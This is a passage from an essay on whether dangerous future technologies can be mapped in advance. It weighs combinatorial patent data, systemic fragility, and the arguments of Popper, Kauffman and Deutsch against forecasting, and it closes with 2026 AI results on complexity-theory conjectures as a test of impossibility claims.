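Critics of mapping can fairly answer that the equation with an improvement term also produces exponential growth just before its explosion, so the patent data cannot rule out an explosion. The data do show that inventors have tried only a tiny part of the space. According to Youn and colleagues, about 60 per cent of patents use a new combination of codes, and the other 40 per cent reuse a combination from an earlier patent. If inventors chose at random from so many possibilities, they would almost never repeat a combination, so they evidently stay close to what already works. Their training and their markets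 keep them there, and many of the other combinations, such as "espresso-making toothbrushes", would be of little use. If future inventors behave in the same way, mappers will have far fewer combinations to consider than the totals suggest.

### Words, recipes and drugs

*The mathematical structure of innovation* (Fink and Teimouri, 2019) measures how many combinations are worth having. In its model, a technology is a set of components, and a fixed recipe book determines which sets work. An inventor with a random selection of components can make every technology that needs only those components.

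People can also turn a combination into a single component. GPS, for example, combines atomic clocks, satellites and receivers, and engineers now use it as one part of guided missiles and earthquake monitors. Fink and Teimouri call this step technological recursion. It reduces the number of parts needed for anything that contains the combination, but it also gives inventors one more component to search through.

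A small example shows both effects. The letters a, b, c and d can spell ten English words if letters may repeat. One word needs a single letter, five need two different letters and four need three. Someone who draws one letter at random can spell 0.25 words on average. If "ad" is added as a fifth component, four words need only one component each, and the average rises to 0.8. The average also rises for someone who draws two components, from 1.33 to 2.1, but it falls from 4.25 to 4 for someone who draws three. Most other combinations of these letters do not help at any number of draws.

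Fink and Teimouri then ran the same test on 38,970 English words made from 26 letters, 56,498 recipes made from 381 ingredients, and 1,363 drug therapies made from 901 drugs. They tested every combination of up to five components that occurs in at least one word, recipe or therapy. In the table, a combination is useful if turning it into a single component would raise the number of things an inventor could expect to make.

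| | Combinations tested | Useful | Share useful | Useful ones that are complete technologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 128,413 | 4,426 | 3.4% | 98.70% |
| Recipes | 65,157,341 | 9,839 | 0.015% | 96.88% |
| Drugs | 3,130 | 1,381 | 44% | 98.62% |

Fink and Teimouri describe useful combinations as rare. This is clearly true of recipes and fair for words, but nearly half of the drug combinations tested helped. However, the test included only combinations that appear in a therapy, and 901 drugs form more than 400,000 pairs alone. The same restriction makes useful combinations of ingredients look more common than they are. The 381 ingredients form about 66 billion combinations of two to five, of which only about one in a thousand occurs in any recipe and about one in 6.7 million is useful.

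The other finding is that the useful combinations are nearly always complete technologies, meaning whole words, recipes or therapies rather than fragments. This fits the economist Brian Arthur's view that people build new technologies out of working ones. When Fink and Teimouri made 20 such replacements in a row, choosing the best pair each time, the number of things an inventor could make rose between 2-fold and 28-fold.

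They think recursion helps explain why long-term technological prediction has gone so badly. Each year's technologies consist partly of the previous year's, so a forecaster looking far ahead has to get one layer right before starting on the next, while the space of possible technologies keeps growing. Someone with a 90 per cent chance of getting each layer right has only a 35 per cent chance of getting ten in a row.

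That calculation overstates the difficulty if later layers do not depend on the details of earlier ones. The designer of an earthquake monitor needs to know what GPS does, but not how its atomic clocks work. Cayley relied on this kind of independence when he specified an aircraft engine without designing one.

Useful combinations are rare, which should also help a mapper, because the map can omit almost everything in the space. Based on the result about complete technologies, someone who tested only whole recipes would have to examine at most 56,498 combinations instead of 65 million, and would still find about 97 per cent of the useful ones.

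However, Fink and Teimouri could look up which combinations work because cooks, doctors and speakers of English had already found them. Nobody has such a record for future technologies. A mapper can infer that few combinations will work, but still has to find them. "Useful" here also means useful for building other things, and a technology that destroys civilisation will never be part of anything else. A mapper who searched for good building blocks could therefore miss the technologies that Ćirković wants to find.

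### Dangers that lie between technologies

Some dangers, like the collapsing ground in Manheim's landscape, may not belong to any one technology. The fragile world hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain to come. Manheim starts from a system that needs all of its N parts, where part i fails independently with probability F_i. The probability that the system fails is

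1 − (1 − F_1) × (1 − F_2) × … × (1 − F_N)

If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, a system with three parts has a 3 per cent chance of failing and a system with 100 parts has a 63 per cent chance. A family farm once needed little more than the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and it could borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips and remote servers that schedule irrigation for the corn.

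Parts that can fail together make mapping even harder. Carmakers had tried to protect themselves against supply interruptions, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all their metallic paint suppliers bought pigment from the same factory, which the tsunami had shut down. A tech tree would not have revealed this, because its arrows show what people need to invent something, whereas fragility depends on what a system needs to keep running. A map of fragility would need different arrows, and someone would have to redraw them whenever a firm changed its supplier.

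Manheim says the hypothesis fails if any of its assumptions is false. At least one critical system, such as agriculture or transport, must keep trading resilience for efficiency. Economic growth must not create so much abundance that spare capacity becomes cheap. And fragility must stay hard to identify. Mappers could try to make this last assumption false by finding weak points early enough for people to add backups. The shared pigment factory was easy to find once somebody traced the orders, and later research on other industries found that 12 to 13 per cent of firms' direct suppliers relied on the same supplier further up the supply chain. This tracing is a form of mapping, but it covers the present rather than the technologies of 2075.

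*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea further by separating complicated systems from complex ones. A jet engine is complicated, meaning intricate but understandable from its parts. The world economy is complex, because its behaviour emerges from countless interactions, a small change can have large effects, and nobody can know its full state. For example, one container ship blocking the Suez Canal in March 2021 cost billions of dollars in lost trade. This distinction weakens Ćirković's comparison with car repair, because a car is complicated rather than complex, and a mechanic's success is little evidence that anyone could diagnose the world economy.

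It also supports the critic's worry about threats that work through society. Arnscheidt and colleagues think AI could lead to catastrophe by destabilising societies and economies well before anyone builds artificial general intelligence. The work needed to model such cases can grow exponentially. If the outcome depends on ten yes-or-no facts about a society, there are 1,024 combinations to examine, and with 30 such facts there are more than a billion.

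But this is the work needed to predict what would happen in every case, and a mapper may settle for less. The critic described the threat to public debate in a sentence or two, without modelling anything. That description includes a class of technology, the kind of harm it could do and how the harm would come about, which is roughly what an entry on a coarse map would contain. Similarly, Arnscheidt and colleagues hold that nobody can know the full state of the global system, but they still identify three trends that make it more vulnerable: closer connections, less diversity and more reliance on advanced technology.

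### A full list and a coarse map

There are too many possible interactions to list in full. The 1,757 domains alone have more than 10^528 possible subsets, and no computer will ever go through them all. The critic would be right if mapping the technology space meant listing its contents.

But people often describe things they could never list. Nobody can record the position of every air molecule in a car tyre, but a mechanic can predict how the pressure will change on a hot day, because the individual positions don't affect the pressure. Similarly, the rocket equation's result about gunpowder holds for every possible single-stage design. An argument that relied only on the number of possible designs would count against this result too, so the argument must be flawed.

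A coarse map fails when small details change large outcomes. Weather forecasters know the physics of the atmosphere well, but tiny errors in their measurements grow until a forecast for a particular day next month is useless. In Bostrom's bomb example, the small detail is which materials a chain reaction needs. A map drawn before anyone knew this might have had an entry for nuclear bombs, but the entry would have been the same whether they needed plutonium or only a battery and some glass, so it would not have shown how many people could build one.

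So the critic has to show both that the space is large and that differences too fine for a coarse map often determine whether a class of technology is dangerous. The second claim is probably true of some classes and false of others. A rocket's danger depends mostly on the energy in its fuel, but a few mutations may determine whether a virus can spread between people.

A mapper can respond by mapping some regions in more detail than others. Twenty domains form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 groups of four. At an hour each, one analyst could examine all of these in about three years. The difficulty is choosing the twenty. Work on dangerous viruses would be on anybody's list, but a carmaker making such a list in 2010 would probably not have thought to include pigment.

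## The case that future inventions cannot be listed even in principle

There are very many pairs and triples of technologies, but enough analysts with enough time could work through them all. Popper and Kauffman make the stronger claim that no amount of work would finish a list of future inventions, because nobody can know about some inventions, or even name them, until someone has invented them. Ćirković asks anyone who calls a technology map impossible to prove it, and these arguments are the closest critics have come to a proof.

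### Predicting one's own discoveries

Popper's target was historicism, his word for the view that social science exists mainly to predict history and can do so by discovering the laws or trends behind it. His main example was Karl Marx, who thought capitalism would break down into socialism as necessarily as a seed turns into a shoot. Popper condensed his case into five steps in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, quotes them while attacking attempts to plan for the far future. In paraphrase they are:

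1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that predicts events as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism, which aims at such a theory, collapses.

The argument depends mainly on step 2. Popper thought this step convincing in itself, because if knowledge grows, people cannot know today what they will learn only tomorrow. He also gave a formal proof in a later book, *The Open Universe*, and credited the technique to Alan Turing. He claimed to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, because the answer would come too late to be a prediction. He applied this to whole societies too, treating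 a society of scientists and computers as a larger predictor.

A case much simpler than Popper's proof shows how self-prediction can fail. Suppose a machine must announce at noon whether it will display a 0 or a 1 at one o'clock, and its builder has wired it to display whichever digit it did not announce. No announcement can be right, even though nothing about the machine is random. Step 2 doesn't seem to require an indeterministic world either, since even in a fully deterministic one nobody could know a discovery before making it. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, nevertheless traces the step to Popper's belief that the world is less like a clock than like a cloud, shapeless and unpredictable.

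Popper immediately qualified the argument. He said it refutes historical predictions only to the extent that new knowledge may influence the outcome, and that it allows economists to predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Masrani's opening claim, that Popper proved it impossible to predict the future of humanity, is much stronger. Thomas Malthus's prediction of mass starvation, based on the population trends and farming methods of his day, is a good example of the kind of prediction Popper's argument was aimed at. As McDonough points out, Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food.

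McDonough also notes that Marx's own books were new knowledge. Capitalists could read them, learn where capitalism was weak, and change their practices to prevent the revolution. A technology map would affect its own predictions in the same way, but the effect may be welcome. If governments learn from the map that a weapon is possible and guard a material needed to build it, they prevent the disaster, which is the map's purpose.

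### What people can know about a discovery in advance

Step 2 is hard to dispute if it concerns the content of a discovery, but much less plausible if it means that nobody can predict anything about the discovery. The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read human DNA in about 15 years. It announced success in 2003, although other scientists did not fill the last gaps until 2022. The planners knew what kind of thing they would learn and roughly when, without knowing most of the sequence. They already had methods that worked, though slowly. Cayley had no working methods when he foresaw flight, and his predicted date was far off.

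Philosophers have been arguing about Popper's reasoning for decades. In 1978 Peter Urbach asked, in the title of an article, whether any of Popper's arguments against historicism is valid. In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Sandberg (2021) discussed where the critique "overshoots its goal" and how people might study the long-run future using claims that evidence could refute.

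The difference between laws and trends helps to sort the claims on a technology map. Masrani reports an objection from Max Daniel, a scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Climatologists predict the climate of 2100, and Daniel sees no reason to think that predicting dangerous AI differs in kind and not only in difficulty. Masrani replies that climate forecasts rest on laws of physics, while the AI forecasts rest on trends such as the growing number of transistors on a chip. Laws hold everywhere and always, which is why astronomers can say that Halley's Comet will return in 2061. Trends stop, so a child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at two will not be fifty feet tall at fifty.

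The contrast is too simple, because a climate forecast also needs an assumption about how much carbon dioxide people will emit, which depends partly on what they invent. But if laws are a sound basis for long-range claims, exploratory engineering has that basis too. Tsiolkovsky's result about liquid fuels is even safer than a forecast about a comet, because people might one day learn to move comets, but nothing they choose to do could make his calculation wrong. So Popper's argument does not refute claims about what is possible, at least where established physics supports them, but it counts heavily against predicted dates that depend on a discovery.

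Later discoveries can overturn some claims about what a technology depends on. People can make a nuclear bomb from plutonium, and no later discovery will change that. But the claim that a bomb *requires* plutonium or highly enriched uranium covers every possible route, including any that relies on science nobody has done yet. A discovery could add an alternative and turn an "and" in the tech tree into an "or". A government that guards plutonium to protect its citizens is relying on this second claim, so it has to keep checking whether the claim is still true.

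Popper's argument is strongest against claims about how a technology will affect society, which were his intended target. Even there, a mapper can make the conditional predictions that Popper allowed. The argument is compatible with a coarse map, but it implies that nobody can mark on the map where undiscovered science has left gaps.

### The inventor of the wheel

In 1981 MacIntyre published a version of the argument set in the Stone Age. One person predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster struggles to describe a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because the forecaster has just invented it. Predicting an invention includes saying what it is, and saying what a wheel is amounts to inventing it. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict an invention that consists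 of a radically new concept.

This argument works only if the prediction has to contain the whole concept. The forecaster could have predicted that someone would find a way for one person to move a load that then took ten. That prediction describes what the invention does but not how it works, so someone could make it without having thought of the wheel. However, harnessing an ox would also make it come true, and a boat might too. A vaguer prediction is more likely to be right but less helpful to anyone trying to prepare. MacIntyre himself accepts some vague predictions, and grants that putting more qualified scientists to work on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely.

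Mappers also don't object to inventing things on paper, since exploratory engineering consists mostly of doing so. Ćirković's map would need an entry for the wheel, and after that conversation it could have one. The paradox concerns only whether the entry should count as a prediction. MacIntyre does establish that the map can never include a concept that none of its makers has had, even as a labelled blank.

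He also chose an invention that is easy to build once someone has thought of it. A Stone Age carpenter who heard the conversation might have made a wheel within a month. Nielsen's recipes for ruin are similar, whereas the Moon rocket took decades to build after Tsiolkovsky's equation.

### Prediction and prophecy

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch distinguishes prediction from prophecy. A prediction is a conclusion drawn from a good explanation, such as the theory of gravity, while a prophecy is a claim to know what nobody can know yet. He counts forecasts about the distant future of civilisation as prophecies because that future will depend partly on knowledge that does not exist yet.

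In *Against Bayesianism*, a podcast interview with Joe Walker, he gave the example of someone forecasting energy production in 1900. The forecaster would have left out nuclear power, because radioactivity had only recently been discovered and nobody knew it could supply useful energy. A forecaster who somehow knew that nuclear power was coming would sensibly have concluded that it would replace much of the world's fossil fuel by mid-century, so carbon dioxide would not build up and there would be no global warming. That forecast would also have been wrong, because the forecaster could not have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear energy.

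The example contains one mistake about what is possible and another about how society would respond. The first did not last long. By 1914 H. G. Wells, who had read the chemist Frederick Soddy on the energy inside radium, had published a novel with atomic bombs in it. Wells knew nothing of fission, which was not discovered until 1938, and his bombs go on exploding for days. But a map redrawn every ten or fifteen years could have included weapons powered by atomic energy three decades before Hiroshima. This is no evidence that novelists make good forecasters, since they imagine plenty of things that never happen. It does show that a technology nobody could foresee in 1900 could be roughly described by 1914.

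Deutsch also denies that anyone can work out even the probability of an outcome that depends on new knowledge. If he is right, this is a serious problem for Ćirković, because a mapper who had searched for black balls and found none would want to know how likely the search was to have missed one.

A mapper could try to estimate this by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count fish. Two teams look for dangerous technologies without talking to each other. If each finds 20 and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is

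20 × 20 / 10 = 40

The teams have found 30 between them, so about 10 remain. The calculation assumes that each search has a reasonable chance of finding every danger, but a search in 1900 had no chance of finding the atomic bomb. Deutsch's objection holds for dangers like this, which depend on science not yet discovered. A search that finds nothing is very weak evidence against them, though it is good evidence against dangers that rest on known science.

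### The uses of a screwdriver

Popper's argument depends on the growth of knowledge, while Kauffman's depends on what people do with ordinary objects. Kauffman developed it for economics with the economist Roger Koppl, the management scholar Teppo Felin and the mathematician Giuseppe Longo, and he and Koppl restated it with Abigail Devereaux in 2024.

Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues (2014), in *Economics for a creative world*, start from the way physicists describe a system. They use a phase space, an imaginary space with one axis for each quantity that matters. A ball rolling along a groove needs two axes, one for its position and one for its momentum. Many economic models work similarly, with an axis for each price and each quantity of goods. The argument against them runs as follows:

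1. To write equations for a system, someone must first list the quantities that the equations are about.
2. New goods, and new uses for old goods, keep changing which quantities matter in an economy.
3. Nobody can list these changes in advance.
4. So nobody can write equations that fix the economy's future course, and no law "entails" that course.
5. So in this strict sense past innovations do not cause later ones. They enable some futures and disable others.

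This is a different difficulty from chaos, in which a tiny error ruins a forecast. A standard example of chaos is the equation

x_{t+1} = 4 × x_t × (1 − x_t)

where x begins between 0 and 1. Suppose that two runs start with values that differ only in the sixteenth decimal place. The gap between them roughly doubles at each step, so after 50 steps it has grown by a factor of about 10^15, to around 0.1, and soon afterwards the runs have nothing to do with each other. But x always stays between 0 and 1, and a forecaster knows that x is the thing to watch. In an economy, according to Koppl and colleagues, the forecaster does not know even that.

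They support step 3 with the example of a screwdriver. Anyone today can list "aerial for a short-wave radio" among its uses, but someone in 1850 would have had to anticipate radio first. They argue that the uses are indefinite in number and have no order, so no algorithm can list them all. Kauffman likes to tell a similar story about a tractor whose engine was so heavy that it broke every chassis the engineers tried. Eventually they noticed that the engine block was rigid enough to be the chassis. The block had always been rigid, but nobody had thought of using its rigidity that way.

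New products also create openings for other products. Yusuke Ohki had 2,000 books cluttering his apartment, scanned them into his iPad, and realised that other people in Tokyo would pay for the same service. His company, BookScan, soon had competitors. The iPad's designers probably did not have this use in mind. Koppl and colleagues compare this to the swim bladder, which probably evolved from the lungs of fish and lets them float at a steady depth. Once it existed, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live only inside swim bladders, and no biologist could have listed this possibility beforehand.

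### Does it follow that nobody can draw a map?

The claim about algorithms is too strong as it stands. A simple program could print every possible string of letters and spaces, shortest first and then in alphabetical order. It would eventually print "use it as an aerial for a short wave radio", which is one of about 10^60 strings of its length. So an algorithm can list the uses and even put them in order. But it cannot identify which strings describe real uses, and a reader in 1850 could not have done so either. Koppl and colleagues come closer to this point when they cite the economist Ulrich Witt, who holds that no algorithm can replace the judgement that separates sensible combinations from senseless ones. That seems plausible, but they support it with examples rather than a proof.

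Even if future inventions cannot be listed completely, people may still be able to describe large parts of the set. In computer science, for example, Turing's work implies that no algorithm can list all the programs that run forever without also listing some that stop. Yet anyone can name as many programs that run forever as they like, and a program whose only instruction is to repeat itself is an obvious example. Since a technology map covers only part of the technology space, it does not need the complete list that Kauffman rules out. His own TAP equation does not need one either, since it tracks how many objects exist without identifying them.

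Physics also supplies axes that stay fixed. A new use for a screwdriver adds to the list of goods and services, but it adds no new variable alongside mass, energy and momentum. Koppl and colleagues agree that physicists can set out their phase spaces in advance. Exploratory engineers work in physical terms, so this argument does not refute their claims about what is possible, and neither did Popper's.

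The dependencies between technologies are much easier to map backwards from a goal than forwards from an existing tool. The list of things people could do with a screwdriver has no end, but someone who starts with a goal, such as putting a satellite into orbit, only has to work out what a particular design would need. Drexler worked backwards in this way from his molecular factory. Koppl and colleagues place powered flight outside the adjacent possible even in the 1860s, 150 years before they wrote, but Cayley had already worked out what the missing engine had to do about half a century before the 1860s.

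The argument is strongest against claims about what a technology will do to society, because these depend on the uses people find for it. It therefore also applies to claims about danger. In May 1946, the physicist Louis Slotin was at Los Alamos, using a screwdriver to keep apart two halves of a metal shell around a ball of plutonium. The screwdriver slipped, the shell closed, and the resulting burst of radiation killed him nine days later. Nobody in 1850 could have listed this use of a screwdriver. But the danger came from the plutonium, and a map with a warning about plutonium would have covered the accident whatever tool Slotin used. A coarse map can deal with unlisted uses if the danger comes mainly from a few ingredients its makers know about, but it will work poorly where harmless things become dangerous only because of how people use them.

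### What the economists conceded

Four economists commented on the paper in the same issue of the Journal of Institutional Economics. One of them, Pavel Pelikan, suggested that an economic cause might make its effect more likely without guaranteeing it. Koppl and colleagues replied that probabilities require a known set of possible outcomes, and that nobody can generally define these probabilities unless the events "are described only in very general terms".

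That exception matters for mapping because a coarse map describes everything in general terms. For example, someone either will or will not build a new kind of weapon able to kill a million people before 2075. These two outcomes cover every weapon that people might invent, including those nobody has imagined, so the probability is easy to define, although good evidence for a particular number may be very hard to find. Deutsch would reject any such number as prophecy. So even people who agree that nobody can list future inventions disagree about whether anyone can estimate the chance of a broad class of them.

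Witt complained that the paper denied the principle of causation. The reply was that cause and effect still operate in the economy, but that the mainframe computer, for example, enabled the personal computer without causing it. Koppl and colleagues had already written that social life has recognisable regularities and that a science of society is possible. They also accept that biologists can predict broad patterns, such as the appearance of bacteria that resist antibiotics. A coarse map needs entries of this kind. A doctor can expect some mutation to defeat a new antibiotic, and use the drug sparingly for that reason, without knowing which mutation it will be.

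Of the other two commentators, John Foster thought the paper too soft on mainstream economics and too quick to dismiss mathematics, while David Colander thought it too hard on the mainstream. Colander wanted applied economists to work like engineers and look for the strategy that would bring about the best change in an uncertain situation. Koppl and colleagues objected that "best" makes sense only if someone can list all the options and rank them. The same objection would apply to a mapper who claimed to have found the safest possible order for all future inventions, but not to someone who said that a vaccine should come before the virus it protects against, because comparing two known options does not require a list of the rest.

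The four co-authors admitted that they disagreed about what to do in practice. Longo wanted an urgent collective response to the damage that people may be doing to the environment, and their reply mentions rules for new chemicals that might disrupt hormones. A regulator could require every new chemical to be tested for hormone disruption before it goes on sale. This rule would work even though nobody can list the chemicals that companies will invent over the next century, but it would not catch kinds of harm that nobody has anticipated.

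## Who has to prove what

Even Popper's and Kauffman's arguments leave room for a coarse map, and Ćirković places the burden of proof on the sceptic because claims of impossibility have so often failed. Auguste Comte denied that anyone would learn the chemical composition of distant stars, Orville Wright denied that anyone would fly from New York to Paris, and in 1949 John von Neumann concluded that computers had reached their limits. The burden of proof requires the sceptic to supply evidence, and without it the other side may keep its view.

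Ćirković concedes that none of this shows the mapping problem to be solvable. His reply is only about who has to argue next.

### Three famous mistakes

He gives no source for any of the three, and only Comte's holds up well. Comte, a French philosopher, wrote in 1835 that people could work out the shapes, distances, sizes and movements of the stars but could never study their chemistry by any means. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen began matching dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight to particular elements, and astronomers soon did the same with starlight. Comte had reasoned correctly that people could study the stars only by looking at them, but light carries much more information than he supposed.

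The remark about Paris was Wilbur Wright's, not Orville's. Smithsonian Education traces it to the Cairo, Illinois, Bulletin of 25 March 1909, where the word is "airship" rather than "flying machine". In *Air Motoring No More Dangerous than Land Motoring*, Wilbur explained that no known motor could run at the necessary speed for four days without stopping. He added that new inventions usually create new needs, so the airship's eventual use was probably what people could "least predict", a view close to Kauffman's. According to Great Aviation Quotes, Wilbur had told a Paris audience in November 1908 that his earlier mistake about flight had made him give up all prediction, but he made the remark about Paris less than five months later.

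Orville did say something similar in February 1914. Century Ireland's *Orville Wright dismisses prospect of transatlantic flight* reports that he called the men planning such flights "absolutely foolish", because no engine could *at present* withstand 17 or 18 hours at more than 100 miles per hour. This was a reasonable statement about the engines of 1914. John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop crossing in 1919, in about 16 hours.

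The von Neumann quotation may not be genuine. TechRadar's *7 tech predictions that were way off the mark* dates it to 1949 without saying where he wrote or said it. In that version, the sentence continues with a warning, which Ćirković leaves out, that such statements "tend to sound pretty silly in five years". If von Neumann said all of this, he was making the same point as Ćirković.

### What the mistakes are evidence of

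Even with the attributions corrected, Comte and Wilbur Wright were wrong. But each denied that people would achieve one particular thing, so a single success refuted him. A map of future technologies would need a great many successes. Comte's case helps Ćirković most, because a single method, spectroscopy, works on any star bright enough to observe. The equivalent for technology would be a general method for telling possible devices from impossible ones. Exploratory engineering partly does this where the science is already established.

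People also remember wrong claims of impossibility better than correct ones. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop examining perpetual-motion machines and attempts to square the circle, double the cube or trisect an angle with ruler and compass. Nobody had yet proved the three constructions impossible. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch recalls in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a Computational Complexity post, that for a long time people "knew" trisection was impossible without having a proof or any notion of what one would look like. Proofs for the cube and the angle came in 1837 and for the circle in 1882, and the law of conservation of energy ruled out perpetual motion. The Academy was right about all four, which is probably why it seldom appears in collections of foolish predictions. If experts made 1,000 confident claims of impossibility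 and got 950 right, someone who read only a collection of the other 50 would think experts were always wrong.

The critic can also cite these mistakes as evidence. Wilbur Wright helped to invent the aeroplane, yet he misjudged what it would do within two decades. A mapper would have to make thousands of such judgements about machines that nobody has built. Ćirković denies in a footnote that these mistakes are comparable to optimistic forecasts that failed for political or social reasons. His example is cheap nuclear power, which he says we lack because of unwise decisions in the 1970s and 1980s. This is a fair defence of a map that covers only what is possible. But it does not excuse Comte or Wright, who were wrong about what was possible, and it does little to defend a map of dangers, because how dangerous a technology is depends partly on politics.

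He also cites Amara's law, named after the forecaster Roy Amara, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. If the law is right, forecasters err in a consistent direction at each range, and a mapper could try to correct for that.

### Clarke's law

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Arthur C. Clarke proposed as his first law that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, while one who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. The law is partly a joke. Clarke supported it with good anecdotes but did not count the cases in which the elderly scientist was right.

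Clarke's diagnosis of the mistakes is more useful. He calls some of them failures of nerve, in which an expert has all the relevant facts but won't follow them to their conclusion. Others are failures of imagination, in which the vital facts are still undiscovered and the expert doesn't allow for them. Exploratory engineering works well against failures of nerve, because anyone can check the calculation. It can't correct failures of imagination, and Clarke's own example of these is Comte. Someone mapping future technologies in 1835 would have understood the lines in a spectrum no better than Comte did, so Ćirković's map would probably have failed too in this case, which is the best documented of his three examples.

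### Many routes to one goal

In *Technology Forecasting*, the essayist Gwern Branwen gives a better reason for distrusting claims of impossibility. He argues that most technological goals are disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes is enough. Critics tend to treat them as conjunctive, as if every step had to succeed, so they find one weak step and declare the goal hopeless. Engineers then reach it by another route. Balloons, propellers, jets and rockets all get people into the air, even though a critic of the Wrights could have said correctly that their methods would never reproduce the flight of a bird. The leaders of the Manhattan Project pursued several ways of making bomb material at once, and needed only one to work.

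The difference is large. Suppose there are five independent routes and each has a 20 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67

whereas the chance that all five work is

0.2^5 = 0.0003

Wilbur Wright's argument about Paris shows how a critic can overlook a possible solution. New York is about 3,600 miles from Paris, so a four-day flight would average under 40 miles per hour. Wright was thinking of a slow aeroplane with a motor that ran the whole way without stopping. But engineers could also build a faster aeroplane, whose motor wouldn't have to run for as long. Charles Lindbergh made the flight in a day and a half in 1927, averaging about 108 miles per hour.

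Gwern allows two exceptions. The first is a law of physics that rules out every route at once. He applies this to cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. To refute it, a critic would have to show that the information in a brain is lost within minutes or hours of death. Multiplying a string of pessimistic guesses about hospitals and company bankruptcies doesn't refute it, since most of those steps have alternatives. The second exception is a bottleneck that every route must pass through. Breeding embryos over many generations in a laboratory requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and Gwern thinks there is probably only one effective way to do that. Writing a whole genome from scratch can use any of several chemical methods, so he bets that it will arrive first, even though embryo breeding had a head start.

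That bet is a small piece of technology mapping. It depends on which links in the tech tree are "ands" and which are "ors", but it doesn't require predicting dates.

### Is a complete map conjunctive?

Mapping is disjunctive in one respect, since a mapper can find a given danger through physics, patents, surveys of experts or luck. But a complete map has to include every danger. If there are 20 black balls and a survey has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each, the chance of finding them all is 0.9^20, or 12 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is 82 per cent. Gwern's argument therefore doesn't support a promise to find them all.

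A partial map is much easier to make. A survey with only a 20 per cent chance of finding each of the 20 black balls would almost certainly find at least one, and governments could act on whatever it found. Finding 18 of the 20 would reduce the danger, but governments still could not conclude that they were safe, because either of the two missed balls could destroy civilisation.

Gwern's argument also creates a problem for mappers, because the more routes there are to a goal, the harder it is to stop people from reaching it. A government that guards plutonium is assuming that nuclear weapons have a bottleneck. If most technologies can be reached by as many routes as Gwern thinks, such bottlenecks will be rare, and a map will often show no convenient point of control.

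### Refuted in October, proved in November

In the autumn of 2026 computer scientists got an unusually clean test of their beliefs about impossibility. One of these beliefs concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of on/off switches can be set to meet every condition on a list. Each condition names three switches and a position for each, and is met if at least one of the three is in its named position. With n switches there are 2^n possible settings. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Under this hypothesis, an algorithm could be faster than trying every setting, but its running time would still grow exponentially with the number of switches.

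The hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, explains that OpenAI found an algorithm whose running time has an exponent proportional to n × log log n / √(log n), which grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes the hypothesis, with an algorithm that counts the solutions as well. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Fortnow points out that those problems may still be hard, but the hypothesis can no longer be used to support that conclusion.

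Two years earlier, Gasarch had written down why he believed this hypothesis and two others like it. One reason was that many people had worked on the problems without finding a fast enough algorithm, which he admitted was not mathematical evidence. He published the note in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), after AI had refuted all three hypotheses. One of the others concerned the time needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. People thought this time had to grow essentially as n², where n is the length of the list, but n^1.9992 is enough. For a list of a million numbers, that is an improvement of about 1 per cent before any overheads. Gasarch also believed a fourth conjecture, which implies that even approximate answers to many problems are hard to find. It turned out to be true, so he scored himself one out of four.

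In November a much older belief in impossibility proved correct. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the result using the determinant and the permanent, two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n-by-n table, each is a sum of n! products, which is more than two quintillion when n is 20. The determinant can still be calculated quickly. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that the permanent can't be calculated quickly with additions and multiplications, and Anthropic published a proof. The number of operations needed for the permanent must grow at least as fast as 2 raised to a multiple of (log n)^(4/3), which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

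Gasarch had expected either a faster algorithm or a long lull, and had never considered that someone might prove a limit. Soon afterwards OpenAI proved that multiplying two n-by-n tables takes at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions, which essentially matches an algorithm it had released in October. This proof covers every possible method of that kind, including those nobody has thought of, so it is not absurd to ask a sceptic to prove a universal negative.

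These cases are not a random sample of beliefs about impossibility. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it was given. But they still show that a belief based on many failed attempts can turn out to be true or false, and a list of examples like Comte and Wright includes only the false ones.

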